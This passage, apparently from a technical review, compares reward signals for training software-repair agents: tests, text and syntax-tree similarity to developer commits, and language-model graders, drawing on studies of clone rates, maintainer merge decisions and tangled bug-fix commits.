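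Both measures pool attempts at different tasks, so they can hide whether a grader separates good attempts from bad ones at the same task, which group-based training depends on. For example, if nine of ten attempts succeed at one task and one of ten succeeds at another, a grader that gives 0.9 to every attempt at the first and 0.1 to every attempt at the second has perfect calibration and an AUC of 0.90. But the scores within each group are identical, so the model learns nothing from them.

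Shum and colleagues derive the importance of calibration from a simpler training method that uses the raw reward. Their experiments instead used GSPO, which, like GRPO, compares attempts within a group, so a grader that is too generous by the same amount every time would do no harm. The two graders' training data also differed. The failed grader's data had four failures for every success, all from one source, while the successful grader's data had two successes for every failure and came from several sources. The experiment shows that a grader that selects well can still train a model poorly, but it doesn't show which property of the graders made the difference.

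### A grader that compares candidates with each other

*Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduces R4P, a grader that reads the issue and four candidate patches side by side and lists the ones it classifies as correct. It assigns rewards without using a developer patch, tests or a record of the agent's work.

Comparing candidate patches with each other partly makes up for the lack of a reference patch. If one patch reads a dictionary entry directly and another allows for a missing entry, the difference points to a possible bug. Xu, Tan and colleagues used GRPO to train R4P to classify patches in groups of four. They labelled the patches by running tests, and the reward was the share of the four that R4P classified correctly. Training raised its accuracy on patches from other agents from 61.9% to 72.2%, and the trained model classified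 all four correctly in 41.8% of groups.

Mini-SE, a simple agent that can search and edit code but not run it, was trained with R4P's verdicts as its only reward. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 10 points to 26.2%. When R4P also chose among 16 of Mini-SE's patches, the score reached 32.8%.

R4P can be a useful reward even with an error rate of 28%. About 16% of the agent's patches were correct at the start of training. If R4P makes mistakes equally often on correct and incorrect patches, about a third of the patches it rewarded at that stage would have been correct. That is twice the starting rate, so on average the reward pushes the agent in the right direction. Xu and colleagues warn that a fixed grader may become less reliable as the agent changes.

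R4P is also less accurate on short patches, so it is poorly suited to grading a fix like the one for `last_n`. The R4P paper recommends withholding rewards for extremely short patches. Its agent trained on issues from R2E-Gym, which come with tests, but the main experiments didn't train a second copy with those tests as the reward. The 10-point gain therefore shows that training with R4P can improve an agent, but not how R4P compares with tests.

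### No experiment compares all three measures

The comparisons leave a conspicuous gap:

| Experiment | Type of task | Similarity measure | Tests | Language-model grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Cascade | Repairs in repositories | Text | No | Yes, sees the reference |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Single functions | Text and tree together | Yes | No |
| Shum and colleagues | Repository-level agent | None | Yes | Yes, no reference |
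| Xu and colleagues | Repository-level agent | None | No | Yes, no reference |

None of these experiments uses embedding similarity, and none compares tests with any similarity measure on an agent that works in repositories. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains one such agent separately on tests, syntax-tree matching and embedding similarity.

Combining the existing results gives little evidence that tests beat text similarity. Nvidia's judge did slightly better than text similarity, and SWE-RM did about as well as tests, but they are different rewards and were used to train different models. Nvidia's judge is given the developer's patch, while SWE-RM is given the agent's work and learned from test results.

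Another problem is that the benchmarks grade every model with tests, which is the same kind of grading used to train some of the models. A model trained on similarity may also benefit, because if it writes like the developer, it is more likely to guess a function name that a narrow test requires. A fair comparison would need stronger tests than the developer's and some human review of the patches.

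Several groups now have the thousands of tasks, with both reference patches and working tests, that such an experiment requires. It would need to start from both a weak and a strong agent, because a dense reward may work better early in training and worse later. It would also need more repetition than any of these studies used. Detecting a one-point difference at two standard errors on SWE-bench Verified would require about 14 attempts at each of the 500 problems for a model like Nvidia's, and several training runs for each reward to separate its effect from chance.

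## Whether the commit deserves to be the standard

Even a perfect measure of similarity to the developer's patch would reward an agent for matching one particular solution, along with anything else in the commit. Many working patches look different, and some commits are poor models to copy. But similarity can also capture things that maintainers care about and tests miss.

### How often working patches resemble the developer's

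Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability*, first released in June 2025, compared developers' patches with 1,498 agent patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. Five agent systems wrote the patches, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o. The comparison used a standard classification of code clones, which are pieces of code that duplicate each other:

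| Relation to the developer's patch | Share of working patches, by agent |
|---|---|
| Type 1: identical apart from spacing, layout and comments | 6.5–27.1% |
| Type 2: same syntax, but different names, constants or types | 8.7–13.5% |
| Type 3: similar structure, with statements added, removed or changed | 14.4–20.5% |
| Not a clone | 43–68% |

A language model sorted the pairs, and its labels agreed well with those of two people who checked 50 pairs. The types describe only the code's form, so the near-copy of the `last_n` fix would count as Type 2 because it differs from the reference only in a constant.

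Text similarity can give full reward only to Type 1 clones, so it would reduce the reward for at least 73% of the working patches, and for over 93% of those from the agent that resembled developers least. A tree match that ignores names and constants would also give Type 2 clones full reward. Patches that are not clones, roughly half of all working solutions, would lose the most.

A patch that isn't a clone of the developer's isn't necessarily a different solution, though. OpenHands, an agent that decides its own steps, changed 474 lines on average with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whereas the developers changed 39, so some of its patches may contain the developer's fix along with many other changes. Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence of steps, changed 22 lines on average, and on easy tasks 51% of its working patches were Type 1 or Type 2 clones. SWE-RL's pipeline is based on Agentless, so its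 reward probably penalized fewer correct patches than it would have with a freer agent.

Every agent's code resembled the human commit less as the tasks got harder. A reward based on resemblance would therefore be less reliable on the tasks that a strong agent still has to learn.

Newer agents also write longer patches than developers, mostly because they add tests. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) examined 6,728 working patches by 18 models on the same benchmark. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer, but only 1.09 times as many outside test files. Comparing source code separately from tests would remove most of this difference, but some disagreement would remain, since 18% of the agents' code blocks were outside every function the developer had changed.

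### The case for resemblance

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Commit*, argue that maintainers often reject agents' patches even when the code works, because the agents ignore a project's conventions, cross the boundaries between its parts, and write new versions of functions it already has. Tests rarely detect these problems, while a commit by someone who knows the project shows how to avoid them.

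Li and colleagues' agent learns from commits by taking notes rather than through a training reward. It attempts an old task without seeing the developer's patch, then compares the two patches and writes down what it should have known, such as which internal function to call. It repeats this for more commits and then consults its notes when working on new tasks. The researchers split the history of one internal repository by date, with 24 commits to learn from and seven later ones as test tasks, so the notes can't contain the answers.

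They measured file overlap, which is the number of files that both patches change divided by the number that either changes. They also measured line deviation:

$$\text{line deviation} = \frac{\text{candidate lines} - \text{reference lines}}{\text{reference lines}}$$

A deviation of 1 means the agent's patch is twice as long as the developer's. The agent took notes from commits either one at a time or several in parallel, and used either all the commits or only those of the same kind as the test task.

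| How the agent took notes | File overlap, without → with notes | Line deviation, without → with notes |
|---|---|---|
| In sequence, all commits | 61% → 80% | 1.59 → 0.69 |
| In parallel, same kind | 68% → 80% | 0.88 → 0.62 |
| In parallel, all commits | 72% → 81% | 1.06 → 0.80 |
| In sequence, same kind | 71% → 71% | 1.13 → 1.22 |

The agent without notes had the same setup in every row, but its overlap scores ranged from 61% to 72%, which shows how much chance affects results on seven tasks. Averaged over the four rows, the notes raised file overlap from 68% to 78%. In one task, the agent with notes edited the right file and the other agent edited the wrong one, which alone makes a 14-point difference in a seven-task average.

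Two language models also compared the patches in pairs. They chose the patch from the agent with notes in 26% to 58% of comparisons, depending on the row and the judge. In the one row that Li and colleagues break down by criterion, the agent with notes won more often on closeness to the developer's logic (50% to 25%) but less often on code style (27% to 38%), even though the method is meant to teach conventions.

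Li and colleagues report no test results for these patches. They also mostly treat the developer's commit as the right answer, so their measures can show that the agent came closer to it but not that maintainers would prefer the result.

### What maintainers object to

METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 agent patches without telling them who wrote the patches. Most of the patches had passed the tests, but METR concludes that the maintainers would merge only about half of those that passed.

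That figure includes an adjustment for how strict the maintainers were. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which their own projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. METR divides the agents' merge rates by that 68%. Without the adjustment, the agents' merge rates were between a third and a half of their test pass rates.

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed the tests: poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure to fix the issue. Poor quality included code that was wordy or ignored the project's standards, and METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on quality than the Claude models in the study. These reasons partly support Li and colleagues, but some of the rejected patches didn't work.

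An earlier study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), examined 15 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet in more detail. METR staff, rather than maintainers, reviewed the patches and judged none of them ready to merge. Four had passed the developer's tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Of these four, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, two had other quality problems, and one got the core functionality wrong. The staff estimated that the four would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix.

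A reward for resembling the developer's source code wouldn't address most of those complaints. Trainers often separate the tests from the reference patch, so the comparison can't penalize an agent for writing no tests. An automatic formatter can fix layout with less compute than reinforcement learning.

Duplicated functions are a better argument for using the commit as the standard. One of METR's tasks asked for a function that slices text by visible characters, since a single emoji can consist of several code characters. The developer called a separate function, `numGraphemeClusters`, to count the visible characters, while the agent wrote its own helper to find where each one ends. A similarity score would penalize the agent for the helper, but also for cutting out the text in one step where the developer used a loop, and a maintainer might object only to the helper.

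In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), a study of agents' pull requests on GitHub, only 4.4% of rejections were for technical reasons such as a poor approach or bad code. More common reasons were that the project had moved on or that the pull request was too complex. An agent can't learn that a project no longer wants a change by having its code compared with a reference patch.

The 68% acceptance rate for human patches also weakens the case for using commits as the standard, because a resemblance reward would give all of those patches a perfect score. The sample was only 47 patches, so the margin of error is about 13 points either way. The maintainers were also judging old issues without the usual automatic checks. They rated the average human patch as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so most of their objections were probably minor.

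### Scoring an assistant by the code its user keeps

*Automatically Evaluating AI Coding Assistants with Each Git Commit*, TensorZero's account of its own tool, describes a different way to use commits. The company recorded the suggestions its engineers received in the code editor Cursor and compared them with the code the same engineers later committed.

The program parses each suggested snippet $s_i$ into a syntax tree and searches the committed code for the subtree $t$ with the smallest tree edit distance $d$. The score for a response with $m$ snippets is

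$$R = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\min_t d(s_i, t)}{|s_i|}$$

where $|s_i|$ is the number of nodes in the snippet's tree. If the engineer commits one snippet unchanged and the closest match for another, with 20 nodes, needs five changes, the score is 1 − (0 + 0.25)/2, or 0.875.

The engineer sees the suggestion before writing the commit, so a correct but unusual solution needn't score lower. If the assistant suggests the rewrite of `last_n` and the engineer keeps it, the rewrite scores 1. But the near-copy also scores 1 if the engineer overlooks the wrong digit. The formula also favours short, safe snippets, because it doesn't penalize an assistant for code the engineer had to write alone. For example, a response containing only `return []` would match the developer's fix perfectly.

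TensorZero's chief technology officer found GPT-4.1 less effective for his own work than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. The company calls these results preliminary and says a fair comparison would have to assign models at random. TensorZero used the score to compare models and left open whether training on it would make sense.

### Faults that come with the commit

Developers often put unrelated changes into a bug fix. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2020), in *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits*, had four people label every changed line in 3,498 bug-fixing commits from 28 Java projects. Only 25% of the changed lines were labeled as part of the fix by at least three of the four. Most of the remaining lines were in tests and documentation. In production code, the share was 75% in the median commit but 49% overall, because a few large commits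 contained many other changes.

Text similarity passes this fault on most directly. Suppose the developer of `last_n` also added an unrelated description of the function:

```python
    """Return the last n items of a list."""
```

The description line has 45 characters and the fix has 33. If only added lines are compared, a candidate with exactly the developer's fix and no description scores 66/111, or 0.59. A candidate that adds only the description and leaves the bug in place scores 90/123, or 0.73. An agent would seldom guess the description word for word, but the example shows how little the score depends on fixing the bug.

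A tree match ignores spacing and ordinary comments, but it still rewards an agent for reproducing unrelated restructuring in the commit. An embedding of the whole patch also reflects unrelated changes. Tests have this problem only if they check those changes, as in the SymPy task where the developer fixed three issues but the description mentioned only one.

Tests are worse when a fix contains incidental behaviour, meaning results of the developer's choices that nobody requested. In one task from *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a set of problems in less common programming languages, the agent had to make a check of required fields accept text in a binary format. All three patches from Claude Opus 5.5 did this and kept the existing rule for character lists, but they failed because a test required the developer's particular way of normalizing the text. They passed after the test was repaired.

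Many of the patches that reviewers called uncertain in the PatchDiff study also differed from the reference in unspecified behaviour. Similarity measures put less pressure on a model to copy such behaviour than tests do, because a patch without it loses only part of its similarity score but loses the whole reward if it fails a test.

The developer's own bugs have the opposite effect. Suppose the developer had committed the `n <= 1` version of the `last_n` fix, which passes both tests despite its bug. Text similarity would give a copy of the bug a score of 1 and the correct fix 0.94, and an embedding would also rank the copy first. The tests would accept both, so they would at least not push the agent towards the bug. The usual tree match would also score both the same, but it would favour the buggy copy if the bug changed the code's structure.

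A merge doesn't prove that a change works. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agent-written performance fixes that maintainers had merged. Of 30 fixes, 18 delivered the improvement and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the fix also passed on the old code. A trainer who requires tests that fail on the old code and pass on the new would discard those 17, but one who uses a similarity reward could keep them as references. Because agents now write some commits, a collection of recent merges is also no longer purely a record of human work.

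If a project later reverts a commit, every measure carries the mistake into the reward, because the reference patch and its tests come from the rejected change. None of SWE-RL's filters would catch a fix that the project withdrew a week later.

The agent may also lack information that the developer had. OpenAI traces many faulty benchmark tasks to how open-source maintainers and contributors often settle details in long exchanges. The issue text, the merged code and the tests then don't match. Suppose the maintainers of `last_n` had agreed in such an exchange that a negative `n` should raise an error. If no attempt includes this check, similarity scores fall for the whole group and the ranking may hardly change. If a test checks for the error, either every attempt fails or one that happened to guess the requirement gets the entire reward.

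### Correcting the reference

The most direct way to allow for the variety of working patches is to use several references and score each candidate by its highest similarity to any of them. With both the developer's fix and the rewrite as references, the rewrite of `last_n` scores 1 on text similarity, but the incorrect near-copy keeps its 0.97. In the group of four candidates, the rewrite's advantage is 0.78 and the near-copy's is 0.70, so training would encourage the correct patch and the wrong one almost equally. Adding references can raise the scores of correct alternatives, but it doesn't lower the score of a wrong patch that resembles one of the references.

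Someone also has to check that each additional reference is correct, usually by running tests. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) uses extra patches in a more promising way. For each issue, it collects correct and incorrect patches, then evaluates tests by how well they separate the two. Tests selected this way could improve a training reward, since they would accept different correct solutions and still reject near-copies that are incorrect.

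Comparing only the part of the commit that fixes the issue would reduce the effect of unrelated changes. Documentation and whitespace changes are easy to remove, and removing them from the production code that Herbold and colleagues labelled would raise the share of bug-fixing lines from 49% to about 70%. The labellers disagreed on most of the other lines left, so there is no agreed standard for trimming further. Software can't yet reliably separate the fix from other changes either. The labellers judged 21.6% of the lines that an automatic tool had marked as restructuring to be part of the bug fix.

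Tests can help identify unneeded code in a commit. Goel and colleagues removed each block of code from the developers' patches in turn and reran the tests, which still passed without 33% of the blocks. When they also counted a block as needed if it contributed to the behaviour of the developer's patch, only 3% were unneeded. This stricter check probably counts almost any change in behaviour as needed, including unrelated ones, because it compares the developer's patch with itself. The true share of unneeded blocks is probably between 3% and 33%.

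The choice of check changed whether the agents' or the developers' code looked better. The agents' code scored 2.3 percentage points higher on necessity when the tests were the only standard, but 4.5 points lower when the standard also included the developer's patch.

Goel and colleagues also tried pruning agents' patches using only the tests an agent can see. This removed 67% of the unneeded blocks, but more than half of what it removed was needed, and 11% of the pruned patches no longer solved the task. Trimming a reference this way could delete part of the fix the agent is supposed to learn.

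A trainer could also easily use the project's later history to exclude commits that someone reverted or soon had to repair. This would remove some of the worst references, and it is the only one of these remedies that uses information from after the merge. But survival is weak evidence of quality. The original bug in `last_n` survived until somebody called the function with zero, and code that few people use can stay wrong for years. Good code may disappear because the project replaced a whole component. Requiring a year of survival would also exclude the newest commits, which are the least likely to be in the model's training data already.
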